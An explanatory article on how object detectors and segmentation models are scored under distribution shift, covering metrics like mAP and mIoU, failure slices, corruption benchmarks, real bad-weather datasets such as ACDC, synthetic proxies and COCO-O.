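# Testing object detection and segmentation under distribution shift, and finding where the models fail

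## How detectors and segmenters are scored, and what "out of distribution" means

Object detection and image segmentation are tasks in computer vision, the use of computers to extract information from images. An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. A segmentation model labels pixels. In semantic segmentation, every pixel gets a class such as road or car, and in instance segmentation, each individual car also gets its own outline. Driver assistance, surveillance and medical imaging use these models. Developers train them on images that people have labelled by hand, then measure their accuracy on a separate set of labelled images, usually from the same source. Accuracy often falls when the images come from a different source. Researchers call images that differ from the training data out of distribution (OOD). They have built many benchmarks, which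 are fixed sets of labelled images with fixed scoring rules, to measure how well models perform on OOD images.

Suppose a camera looks down a foggy road with four cars ahead. A pedestrian stands in front of a bicycle, hiding half of it, and a sofa that fell off a lorry lies on the carriageway. The camera's detector learned from clear-weather street images labelled only for cars, bicycles and people. An engineer might want to know whether the detector still finds the cars in fog, whether anything in its output flags the sofa as unknown, and whether it systematically misses bicycles behind people or just missed this one. No single evaluation answers all three questions, partly because of how the ordinary scores work.

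### From boxes to mean average precision

A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. The usual way of scoring this list draws heavily on the Pascal Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge, an annual competition that ended in 2012. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, sets out the rules. They compare a predicted box with a labelled one by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a car's labelled box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 4,000 pixels and cover 6,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.67. If the error were 40 pixels, the IoU would be 3,000/7,000, or 0.43. VOC required an IoU above 0.5 for a box to count as correct, so the box with the 40-pixel error would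 fail.

The scoring software goes through the boxes for one class from highest to lowest confidence and pairs each with a labelled object of that class, if the IoU is high enough and the object is not already paired. A paired box is a true positive. An unpaired box is a false positive, even if it duplicates a correct one, so five boxes on one car count as one true positive and four false positives. A labelled object with no paired box is a false negative. A single badly placed box can therefore produce two errors, a false positive for the box and a false negative for the object it should have matched.

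Two ratios come out of this. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Suppose that on the foggy road the detector returns four boxes with the label "car":

| Confidence | Where the box lies | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | first car | true positive | 1.00 | 0.25 |
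| 0.90 | second car | true positive | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | sofa | false positive | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | third car | true positive | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. At each recall level, the common method uses the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. Here, that precision is 1.00 for recall up to 0.50, 0.75 for recall between 0.50 and 0.75, and zero above that, because the detector drew no box for the fourth car, deep in the fog. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. If the detector also found the pedestrian (AP of 1.00) and missed the bicycle (AP of 0), the mean average precision (mAP) over the three classes is 0.56. A real benchmark does the same calculation after pooling the boxes from all its images.

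COCO, the dataset of everyday photographs that most later work uses, has 80 classes and a stricter rule. According to *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), the software samples precision at 101 levels of recall, repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. The car box with an IoU of 0.67 passes at four of those thresholds and fails at six. If that was the third car's box, and the other correct boxes fitted closely, the scene's mAP drops from 0.56 to about 0.53. Scores on the two scales therefore can't be compared directly. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) treats a value of around 0.5 on the ten-threshold scale as a success. Instance segmentation is scored the same way, with outlines in place of boxes, and the evaluation code in Detectron2,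 an open-source detection library, uses COCO's average precision for both tasks.

### Mean IoU, and what an average can hide

Semantic segmentation has no boxes to pair up, so the counting moves to pixels. For each class, IoU is the number of true positive pixels divided by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and mean IoU (mIoU) is the average of that figure over the classes. The standard version pools the pixels of the entire test set first. Take a small test set with these totals:

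| Class | True positive pixels | False positive pixels | False negative pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 970,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.97 |
| Car | 90,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.86 |
| Bicycle | 9,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.90 |

Suppose a model has an mIoU of 0.91, and the test set's bicycle pixels come from 25 images with one bicycle each. Five bicycles are close to the camera and cover 1,800 pixels each, and the model outlines them perfectly. The other twenty are half hidden behind pedestrians and show only 50 pixels each, and the model misses them all. The model has missed four out of five bicycles, but its IoU for the class, pooled over all images, is still 0.90. Computing the IoU for each image and then averaging would give 0.20.

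The invented numbers are not extreme. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, point to a street-scene dataset in which the front wheel of one car takes up around 600,000 pixels and another whole car around 1,000. They trained 15 networks on 12 datasets and scored them per image as well as over pooled pixels. On PASCAL Context, the per-image mean ranged from 46% to 60% across the networks, but every network scored 0% when only the worst 1% of images for each class were counted. I would read that 0% with some care because their formula takes at least one image per class. For any class that appears in fewer than 200 images, the "worst 1%" is a single image, and one complete miss is enough for a zero. They also note that some very low scores may come from wrong labels. Still, most of the networks did worst on the same images, which is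 unlikely to be chance.

Average precision (AP) can also hide a failure on a small group of objects. Suppose a test set has 1,000 bicycles, 50 of them behind pedestrians, and a detector misses those 50 but finds the other 950 with no false positives. Its AP for bicycles is still 0.95, and the missing 0.05 lowers the average over COCO's 80 classes by only about 0.0006. COCO also reports separate scores by object size, which *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists as under 32 × 32 pixels in area, over 96 × 96, and in between. These scores help when failures depend on size, but they wouldn't isolate this one, because bicycles behind pedestrians come in all sizes.

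### Two ways for an image to be out of distribution

Under covariate shift, the test images look different from the training images, but the classes to be found are the same. Fog, for example, changes how a car looks, but the correct label is still "car". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes this as a change in P(X) between training and test while P(Y | X) stays the same, where X is the input and Y is the label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images and used at night.

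The sofa is a case of semantic shift, in which images contain objects of classes absent from the training labels. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, define this as a change in the set of labels, which is the most useful definition for road scenes. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define it as a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same. Taken literally, that can't describe the sofa, because a sofa on the road changes the picture too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance* defines it as any change in the distribution of labels, which, taken literally, would include a road with more bicycles than usual. Because these definitions differ, a reader can learn little about what was tested from the term "OOD" alone.

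The distinction matters because a good model should keep detecting cars confidently in fog, but should lower its confidence when it encounters the sofa and flag it. Gao and colleagues tested whether methods built for one purpose also serve the other, and found that they mostly don't. Segmentation models trained to cope with new surroundings often failed to pick out unknown objects, and sometimes did worse than models without that training. Models trained to pick out unknown objects became too uncertain about familiar ones whose appearance had changed, such as cars in another colour or pedestrians in other clothes.

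A test that mixes the two shifts is therefore hard to interpret. Wang, Vaze and Han give a common example from image classification, in which researchers test whether a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, can recognise pictures from Places, a collection of scenes, as unlike its training data. Both the classes and the look of the pictures change, so a method might succeed by reacting to either. In segmentation, both shifts can also appear in different parts of one image, as they do on the foggy road, so it makes sense to speak of shifted regions. *Reliability benchmarks for image segmentation* separately measures how well models predict under shift and how well they flag unfamiliar content.

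The engineer worried about cars in fog needs to test accuracy under covariate shift. This means collecting images with the changed appearance, labeling the usual classes, computing mAP or mIoU, and comparing the result with the score on ordinary images. The COCO-O benchmark does this for COCO's classes across several unusual styles.

mAP is close to useless for measuring how a detector handles the sofa. In the table of car boxes, the sofa affected the score only because the detector called it a car. If the detector had drawn no box there, its AP for cars would have been 0.75 instead of 0.69, even though it would still have failed to report the sofa in the road. Testing for such objects requires anomaly detection, where the model scores each pixel or region by how likely it is to belong to no known class, and a test set with the unknown objects marked. Fishyscapes is one such benchmark for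 street scenes.

A bicycle behind a person involves no semantic shift, because bicycle is a known class. It may involve no covariate shift either, since people also stand in front of bicycles in clear weather and in the training data. The detector could fail on every such bicycle even if the test images matched the training images perfectly. Finding out whether it does requires collecting bicycles behind people from many images and comparing the error on them with the error on other bicycles.

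### What counts as a failure slice

A group that fails such a comparison is a failure slice, or error slice. The formal definition is short. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *GH-ESD*, a paper on finding slices automatically, start from a set of evaluation units u, each with a loss ℓ(u). The loss could be 1 for a missed object and 0 for a found one, or it could be 1 − IoU. A group S is an error slice if

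E[ℓ(u) | u ∈ S] − E[ℓ(u)] > τ

that is, if the mean loss in the group exceeds the overall mean by more than a chosen threshold τ. For the 1,000 bicycles above, the loss is 1.00 among the 50 behind pedestrians and 0.05 overall. The gap of 0.95 clears any threshold one would reasonably set.

The inequality isn't enough by itself, because a group containing every object the detector missed would have a mean loss of 1 and pass easily, but nobody would learn anything from it. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, therefore add that the slice should be as coherent as possible, so that people can interpret it. In practice, someone should be able to describe the slice in words, such as "bicycles partly hidden by a person". The worst 1% of images in the segmentation study don't qualify as they stand, because the only thing they are guaranteed to share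 is a low score. Yu and colleagues also look for slices in validation data, which the model has not trained on, because a deep network usually fits its training data so well that it makes few informative mistakes there.

Applying this definition takes some judgement. It does not fix τ, and the choice of overall mean also matters. If bicycles are harder than cars in general, almost any group of bicycles will look bad against the average over all objects, so the fair comparison for bicycles behind people is with other bicycles. A group also needs enough members, because two misses among three bicycles might be bad luck.

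In image classification, the unit of evaluation is the image, which has one label and one loss. The foggy road has four cars, a pedestrian, a bicycle, a sofa and a false "car" box, so it is unclear what the unit should be. Zhang and colleagues allow for several: an object the model got right, a labelled object it missed, a predicted box with nothing behind it, a region where prediction and label disagree, or the whole image. These units need different denominators. The miss rate is a fraction of labelled objects, while the false detection rate is a fraction of predicted boxes. "Bicycles behind people" is a group of labelled objects, while "sofas mistaken for cars" is a group of predictions with no matching labelled object.

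Using the whole image as the unit makes the problem worse. If one wrong box marks an image as a failure, the missed bicycle makes the whole scene a failure, and the fog, the cars and the pedestrian all become possible causes. If the score is averaged over the objects in the image, the correct boxes on the cars and the pedestrian nearly hide the miss. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem for methods that group images by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to summarise a picture. A single embedding for the whole image gives the detected car and the missed bicycle the same description. But a close crop of the bicycle can leave out the reason for the miss, which is the bicycle's position relative to something else in the scene.

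The standard scores also don't give a loss for each object. Average precision is computed over a ranked list of boxes, so whether a detector missed a given bicycle depends on the confidence threshold as well as the IoU threshold. In semantic segmentation, two overlapping cars form a single patch of car pixels. The VOC organisers had labels for individual objects but chose not to score at that level. Wang and colleagues, in their work on mIoU, tried to recover a score for each object. They could count each object's correct and missing pixels exactly, but the false positive pixels didn't belong to any particular object, so they divided them among the objects in proportion to size.

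## Corrupted images and bad weather

An engineer can test how a detector handles fog by using software to add fog to photographs that already have labels. This is much cheaper than photographing real fog and paying people to label the new images. The cars stay where they were, so the original boxes and outlines still fit, and the engineer can make the fog as thin or as thick as the test requires. Researchers call test sets made this way corruption benchmarks.

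### Making and scoring a corrupted test set

The usual method comes from image classification, for which Hendrycks and Dietterich published 15 corruptions in 2019, each at five levels of severity. Noise corruptions change pixel values at random. Blur corruptions imitate a moving camera, bad focus or frosted glass. Weather corruptions include snow, frost and fog, and digital corruptions include pixelation and artifacts from heavy JPEG compression.

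Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied all 15 corruptions to three detection datasets: Pascal VOC, COCO and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The COCO version, COCO-C, contains 75 altered versions of each of 5,000 labelled validation images, which makes 375,000 test images without any new labelling. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a detector performs on corruptions it wasn't trained on, so its rules forbid training on any of the 15. Developers can use four other corruptions for tuning.

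The scoring has two steps. Let P(c, s) be the detector's ordinary score, such as mAP, on the test set with corruption c at severity s. The mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages this over the severities and then over the corruptions:

mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P(c, s)

with N_c = 15 corruptions and N_s = 5 severities. The relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides the result by the score on the clean images:

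rPC = mPC / P_clean

Suppose a detector has an mAP of 40 out of 100 on clean images, and the benchmark has only two corruptions:

| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 38 | 35 | 32 | 28 | 22 | 31 |
| Noise | 30 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

The mPC is the average of 31 and 16, or 23.5. The rPC is 23.5/40, so the detector keeps about 59% of its clean score.

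In results from 2019, Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015, scored 36.3 on clean COCO images and about half that, 18.2, on corrupted ones. On Cityscapes, where many objects are small, it kept a third of its clean score.

A detector can improve on one of these two scores while getting worse on the other. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO photographs that software had repainted in the textures of paintings, which forces a network to rely more on shape. The mPC fell from 18.2 to 14.1, but the rPC rose from 50% to 66% because the score on clean images fell proportionally more, from 36.3 to 21.5. Training on the ordinary and repainted photographs together raised the mPC to 20.4, with a clean score of 34.6. Because the rPC can rise even when a detector gets worse on both clean and corrupted images, the benchmark ranks detectors by mPC and reports the other two numbers next to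 it.

The same experiments suggest that the damage happens in the backbone, the part of a detector that turns the image into features, rather than in the head, which turns the features into boxes. Replacing the backbone of Faster R-CNN with the largest one in the comparison raised the clean score by 5.0 points and the corrupted score by 5.2. Cascade R-CNN, which has a more elaborate head on the original backbone, gained 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones. A better head probably can't recover information that the backbone has lost.

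The amount a corruption changes the pixels does not reliably predict how much it harms detection. Fog and brightness changes alter almost every pixel but leave local shapes intact. Impulse noise alters only a few pixels, yet it hurt detection drastically. Across the 15 corruptions, Faster R-CNN did slightly better where the pixels had changed more (a correlation of 0.45). Because the harm depends on the type of corruption, mPC's equal weights are hard to defend as a forecast for any particular use, since a car surely meets fog more often than impulse noise.

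A year later, Kamann and Rother did the same for segmentation in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, using 19 corruptions and almost 400,000 images. They thought the existing effects were rather unrealistic and added three of their own: camera noise that is stronger in dark areas, blur computed with lens-design software, and lens barrel distortion. Barrel distortion moves objects within the image, so they had to distort the labels to match.

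Results for three of their models show how much a single average across corruption types would hide. The figures are mIoU in percent on Cityscapes, averaged over all severity levels except for noise, where only the three mildest are included. The first two rows are versions of DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation model, with different backbones.

| Model | Clean | Lens blur | Gaussian noise | Snow | Fog |
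|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 47.4 |
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 14.9 | 18.8 | 64.1 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 80.3 | 5.5 | 12.4 | 67.9 |

Of the 12 models in the full comparison, GSCNN performed best on clean images and in fog, and worst under Gaussian noise. Realistic lens blur hardly affected any of these three.

To compare models, Kamann and Rother add up a model's error, 1 − mIoU, over the severities of one corruption and divide by the same sum for a reference model. They call this ratio corruption degradation. With MobileNet-V2 as the reference, Xception-71 has a ratio of (1 − 0.641)/(1 − 0.474), or 0.68, in fog. In snow the ratio is 0.94, so the better backbone hardly helps there. They found that robustness mostly rose with clean accuracy. One exception was a component that an automatic search had designed to maximise accuracy on clean images. It made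 DeepLabv3+ considerably worse on corrupted ones.

### Scoring the worst case

Those two studies are now mainly of historical interest, since all their models date from 2020 or earlier. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), from the University of Mannheim and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, tested 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors in 6,139 evaluations. Many of those evaluations test adversarial attacks rather than covariate shift. In an adversarial attack, software searches for the small pixel changes that do the most damage to one particular model. Fog isn't tailored to a model in this way, so attack results are weak evidence of how a model will perform in bad weather.

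For the corruptions, the researchers fix the severity at 3 and report the lowest score over all corruptions, which they call the generalization ability measure (GAM):

GAM_3 = min over c of P(c, 3)

In the two-corruption example above, GAM_3 is 16, and the average at that severity is 24. If the benchmark gains a third corruption, on which the detector scores 1, the average drops to about 16 and GAM_3 drops to 1. With 20 other corruptions in the benchmark, this failure would barely lower the average, but GAM_3 would still be 1.

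The case for using the minimum is that a detector's good scores on JPEG compression don't help a driver in dense fog. But the minimum discards every other score. Two detectors with the same GAM_3 may be failing on different corruptions, and one may be far better on all the rest. The researchers also computed averages and report that their conclusions stayed the same.

For detectors, the minimum in GAM_3 is taken over 23 corruptions. Fifteen are the familiar ones, and the other eight are "3D" corruptions, which account for distance. In 3D fog, for example, a distant car fades more than a near one, as on a real road. The detectors' scores were reasonable on most corruptions, though well below their clean scores. On a few of the 3D corruptions, including fog and two kinds of motion blur, all the detectors failed almost completely, even Co-DETR and MM Grounding DINO, which had the best clean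 scores and held up best overall. As a result, GAM_3 is very low for every detector in the study.

The researchers keep these corruptions in the score because they consider them very realistic. The corruptions may be realistic, but COCO photographs have no depth measurements, so software has to estimate depth before adding the fog. A score near zero is also hard to interpret without knowing how many objects a person could still find in the same image. When every detector scores near zero, GAM_3 doesn't distinguish them well.

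In both segmentation and detection, models with transformer backbones held up better than models with convolutional ones. A convolutional network builds its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while in a transformer the features of one patch can depend on distant patches from the start. This difference may not explain the result. Among detectors, ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional backbone, did about as well as the transformers. Among segmenters, InternImage generalised best. The researchers count it as a transformer, but its core operation is a form of convolution. Many of the convolutional backbones compared are also ResNets, a design from 2016, so the transformers' advantage may come partly from newer designs and better training.

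Model size mattered less than work on image classification had suggested. The number of parameters correlated moderately with clean accuracy and, for segmentation, more weakly with robustness. Still, several detectors, such as DINO and DDQ-DETR, did well only with a large backbone and generalised very poorly with a ResNet-50. The newest segmenter in the study dates from April 2023 and the newest detector from January 2024, so these results don't cover the large pre-trained models that came later.

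### Photographs of real bad weather

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove through Switzerland for several days with a camera in the car and selected 4,006 images of real adverse conditions, about 1,000 each of fog, night, rain and snow. They kept the conditions separate, so the foggy images come from daytime drives without rain or snow, and they used only stretches where the condition was intense. The labels cover the 19 classes that Cityscapes uses for evaluation, so anyone with a Cityscapes model can test it on ACDC directly. Objects of any other class don't count in the score.

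Fog also hides things from annotators, so Sakaridis and colleagues drove every route a second time in clear daytime weather and used GPS to match each bad-weather image to a clear one from nearly the same spot. Annotators then worked in two stages. In the first, they labelled the bad-weather image alone and left blank any pixel they could not assign to a class with certainty. In the second, they used the clear image and the video from which the bad-weather image came to fill in what they could and correct mistakes. For example, a white patch at the edge of a snowy street might turn out to be road. Cars and pedestrians had moved between the two drives, so annotators had to rely on the video to label those. Annotating an image took 3.3 hours on average.

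If a pixel's label changed between the two stages, it keeps the annotators' final label but is also marked "invalid", meaning that the image alone was not enough to identify it. Invalid pixels still count towards mIoU. Pixels that remained unclear after the second stage have no label and are excluded from both training and scoring, so the score leaves out some of the hardest pixels. On the foggy road from the previous section, the fourth car would count towards the score if the video revealed what it was, and would otherwise be ignored.

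Another test uses the invalid marks and has the model also give each pixel a confidence between 0 and 1. The score rewards low confidence on invalid pixels and penalizes it on valid ones, averaged over many confidence thresholds. DeepLabv3+ scored 70.0% when its confidence was fixed at 1 everywhere. Using its own confidence values lowered the score to 67.8%, while substituting the true invalid marks raised it to 73.3%.

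Accuracy drops sharply from clear to bad weather. HRNet, a segmentation model, scored 80.4% on Cityscapes after training on Cityscapes images, but that version scored only 35.3% on ACDC. After training on ACDC's 1,600 training images, HRNet scored 75.0% on ACDC. So most of the information must still be in the images, and the Cityscapes version lacked training on images like these.

It is harder to tell how much of the loss is due to the weather. Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ separately on each condition and tested every version on all four (mIoU in percent):

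| Tested in | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on fog | Trained on night | Trained on rain | Trained on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | 70.5 |

Training on rain raises the fog score from 45.7% to 65.2%, most of the way to the 68.7% from training on fog itself. Similar weather may explain some of this gain, since rainy and foggy days are both grey. But training on night images also raises the fog score, by almost 13 points, and a dark street has little in common with a foggy one. The ACDC images all share a camera that Cityscapes did not use, and Swiss roads, which make up only a small part of Cityscapes. A good part of the apparent loss to fog therefore probably comes from the new camera and mostly unfamiliar places.

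Bad weather affects some classes more than others. In the versions trained and tested on the same condition, the IoU for bicycles was 40.1% in fog and 69.4% in snow, and for people it was 53.5% and 78.2%. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that fog reduces contrast, and that this most affects distant people and bicycles, which already cover few pixels. This is plausible, and "distant bicycles in fog" would make a good failure slice, but the scores don't confirm it because they are pooled by class and condition, not by distance. The foggy and snowy images also show different bicycles, so the foggy ones may have been further away.

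### Synthetic images as a substitute

A corrupted image differs from the original only in the corruption, so any drop in score is due to the corruption. Cityscapes and ACDC differ in more than the weather, so a drop in score between them can't be attributed to weather alone. If synthetic weather affected models in the same way as real weather, there would be little need to collect images in real fog.

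Michaelis and colleagues found early evidence that a method that helps on synthetic corruptions also helps in real bad conditions, but much less. They used BDD100K, a collection of driving videos tagged by weather and time of day. A Faster R-CNN trained on clear-weather images scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. The loss in rain was small largely because many of the images tagged "rainy" show only a wet road. A version trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Adding repainted images to the training set raised the score by 0.4 points in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night, compared with a rise from 12.2 to 17.2 on the corrupted Cityscapes images. It made no real difference in clear weather or by day.

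Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and scored each one on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC's images of real bad weather. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if the models lie exactly on a rising straight line when one score is plotted against the other, and 0 if the scores have no linear relation.

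| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The worst-case score, GAM_3, correlated with ACDC slightly better than the average did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every type of corruption. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) contains the same kind of analysis and makes a stronger claim, that researchers no longer need to photograph such shifts.

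The correlations don't support a conclusion that strong. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that a linear fit to the other accounts for, which is 58% for the overall average and 12% for fog. Oddly, synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog does. Visual similarity probably isn't the reason, because the frost corruption overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice, which doesn't look much like fog. These results also cover only segmentation. DetecBench contains only synthetic shifts, so testing detectors on natural ones requires other benchmarks, such as COCO-O.

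A correlation of 0.759 is also hard to judge without a baseline. Good models tend to do well on most test sets, so scores on ordinary, clear images will partly predict performance in bad weather. Synthetic images are worth making only if scores on them predict that performance better than scores on clear images do.

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues made this comparison in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024). They generated new images with Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from text, rather than altering photographs. Using only Cityscapes images and their labels, they first trained an add-on that lets the model draw a street scene to fit a given label map. To produce bad weather without using real photographs of it, they then gave the model the label maps of the Cityscapes validation set, together with a caption and a phrase such as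 "in snow". The road, cars and people in the resulting snowy street are supposed to be where the label map puts them, so the map can serve as the correct answer.

They tested 40 segmenters, trained only on Cityscapes, on the generated images, the four conditions of ACDC, and street scenes from India. For each real condition, the table shows how well the models' scores on that condition correlate with their scores on ordinary Cityscapes images and on generated images. The last column is for SDXL, a larger version of the generator.

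| Real condition | Ordinary images | Generated images | Generated with SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The best models of seven designs scored from 12% to 40% on real night images, and a higher score on Cityscapes often did not mean a higher score at night. Scores on the generated images put the models in mostly the right order for night. This is good evidence that synthetic images can help in choosing between models for conditions far from the training data. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable correlation, although that figure is for ranking whole models, not for measuring errors on a rare group of objects.

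For fog and for India, the default generator was no better than the ordinary test set. SDXL did much better on both, but finding that out required real photographs from those conditions. For a condition that nobody has photographed and labelled, such as a sandstorm, there would be no way to check which generator to trust. The approach also depends on the generator following the label map. If it paints a vague smudge where the map has a bicycle, the segmenter is wrongly penalised for missing it. Loiseau and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers in which robustness to synthetic changes barely carried over to natural ones, but they argue that better generators have changed this. They later inserted unknown objects into street scenes in a similar way, and the BRAVO benchmark includes some of their synthetic images.

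### Same ranking, different failures

Both studies compare models by a single mIoU per test set. That may be enough for an engineer who only has to pick the best of several models for foggy roads. But a high correlation between scores on synthetic and real fog does not show that the scores are at the same level. If every model scored half as much on synthetic fog as on real fog, the correlation would be 1, but anyone using the synthetic test to estimate how many cars a model will miss would still be far off.

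The correlation also carries no information about which objects the models miss. Suppose one test set has 100 bicycles in synthetic fog and another has 100 different bicycles in real fog. In each set, half of the bicycles are far away and the other half are close to the camera but partly hidden by a person. Three detectors produce these results:

| Detector | Missed in synthetic fog | Missed in real fog |
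|---|---|---|
| A | 10, all far away | 10, all behind people |
| B | 20, all far away | 20, all behind people |
| C | 40, all far away | 40, all behind people |

The miss rates and the ranking agree perfectly between the synthetic and real tests. An engineer with only the synthetic results would conclude that detector A has trouble with distant bicycles and collect more pictures of them for training. But in real fog, A never misses a distant bicycle, and the new pictures wouldn't help it detect the bicycles it does miss, which are behind people. This example is extreme, but a correlation between overall scores can't rule out this kind of mismatch, whether extreme or mild. With mIoU, the mismatch could even be between classes, because a model that fails to segment poles in one test and riders in the other can have the same average in both.

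To test whether models fail the same way in synthetic and real fog, researchers would need images of the same objects in both. ACDC comes close, because it pairs foggy photographs with clear ones of the same streets. Researchers could add synthetic fog to a clear photograph, run a model on it, and compare the errors with those on the real foggy one. This would work for objects that stay in place, such as buildings, poles and traffic signs, but not for cars, people and most bicycles.

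Corruption benchmarks allow a limited object-by-object comparison. Every bicycle in COCO-C appears once in a clean image and 75 times in corrupted versions of it, always with the same box. An engineer could therefore list the bicycles that a detector finds in the clean images but misses in fog at severity 3. mPC does not include this detail, but anyone with the detector's output can recover it. The engineer would still have to work out what the bicycles on the list have in common.

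## Object detectors on sketches, satellite images and other natural shifts

A simple filter can add fog to a photograph of a dog, but it can't turn the dog into origami. To test detectors on changes of shape, material or artistic style, researchers mostly find and label existing images. They call the differences between these images and the training photographs natural shifts. These images are closer to what a detector may process in use than filtered photographs are, but a drop in score can have several causes, as with ACDC's photographs of real weather.

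### Collecting COCO-O

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected a test set of this kind, *COCO-O*, for detectors trained on COCO. They first chose six domains, meaning conditions or styles that apply to a whole image, and ranked them by how much detail of the object survives. Rain, snow and fog leave most of the detail. Paintings, mostly watercolours, change the style, and handicrafts such as origami and toys change the material. Cartoons keep only rough structure and colour, tattoos can keep even less, and sketches have neither texture nor colour.

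They then typed each domain into search engines together with a COCO class, as in "cartoon + dog". Most results showed a single dog in the middle of the picture. COCO's photographs are usually more cluttered, so they added queries with several classes, such as "cartoon + dog + car". They controlled the number of images per query to balance the classes, and tried several search engines when a query like "fog + bowl + tv" returned few results. The dataset has 6,782 images and 26,624 labelled boxes. Because the labels use COCO's 80 classes, any COCO detector can run on it without retraining. Single-object pictures are still slightly more common than in COCO, but deleting some of them changed two detectors' scores by at most 0.2 points.

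The table shows the size of each domain and the mAP of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR. DETR is an early detector that uses a transformer to predict its boxes. Both have a ResNet-50 backbone. On ordinary COCO images, Faster R-CNN scores 37.4 and DETR scores 42.0.

| Domain | Images | Boxes | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 961 | 4,509 | 25.1 | 30.0 |
| Painting | 954 | 4,879 | 23.3 | 23.9 |
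| Handicraft | 961 | 3,266 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Cartoon | 1,996 | 8,774 | 13.9 | 12.3 |
| Tattoo | 918 | 1,489 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Sketch | 992 | 3,707 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Mean of the six | | | 16.4 | 17.1 |

Faster R-CNN loses 56% of its score on average, but only a third in bad weather and almost three quarters on sketches. Its scores follow exactly the order in which Mao and colleagues ranked the six domains. This supports their idea that detectors depend on fine detail, although six domains are a small sample.

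As with mPC, the equal weights in the overall average don't suit any particular application. For the engineer with the foggy road, 25.1 is the relevant number. Tattoos lower the average as much as cartoons do, even though they have only a sixth as many boxes. Tattoo scores are also unreliable for single classes, because the 1,489 boxes average fewer than 19 per class over the 80 classes.

How much images differ from COCO again doesn't reliably predict how much a detector's score will drop. One measure of that difference is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a classification network computes for two sets of images. By this measure, COCO-O is 132 away from ordinary COCO images and the synthetic COCO-C is only 41 away, but Faster R-CNN loses about half its score on both.

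Some of the domains also don't clearly fit the definition of covariate shift, which assumes that the right label stays the same. COCO has separate classes for bears and teddy bears, so the right label for a handmade toy bear is partly a matter of convention. Most of the detectors failed on the Powerpuff Girls, cartoon characters labelled as people. A detector that draws no box around them has missed a labelled object, but it's debatable whether it has learned the class "person" incorrectly.

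### Effective robustness

A detector may beat an older one on COCO-O simply because it is better at detection in general. Effective robustness is meant to correct for this. It is the detector's score on the shifted data minus the score expected from its performance on ordinary data.

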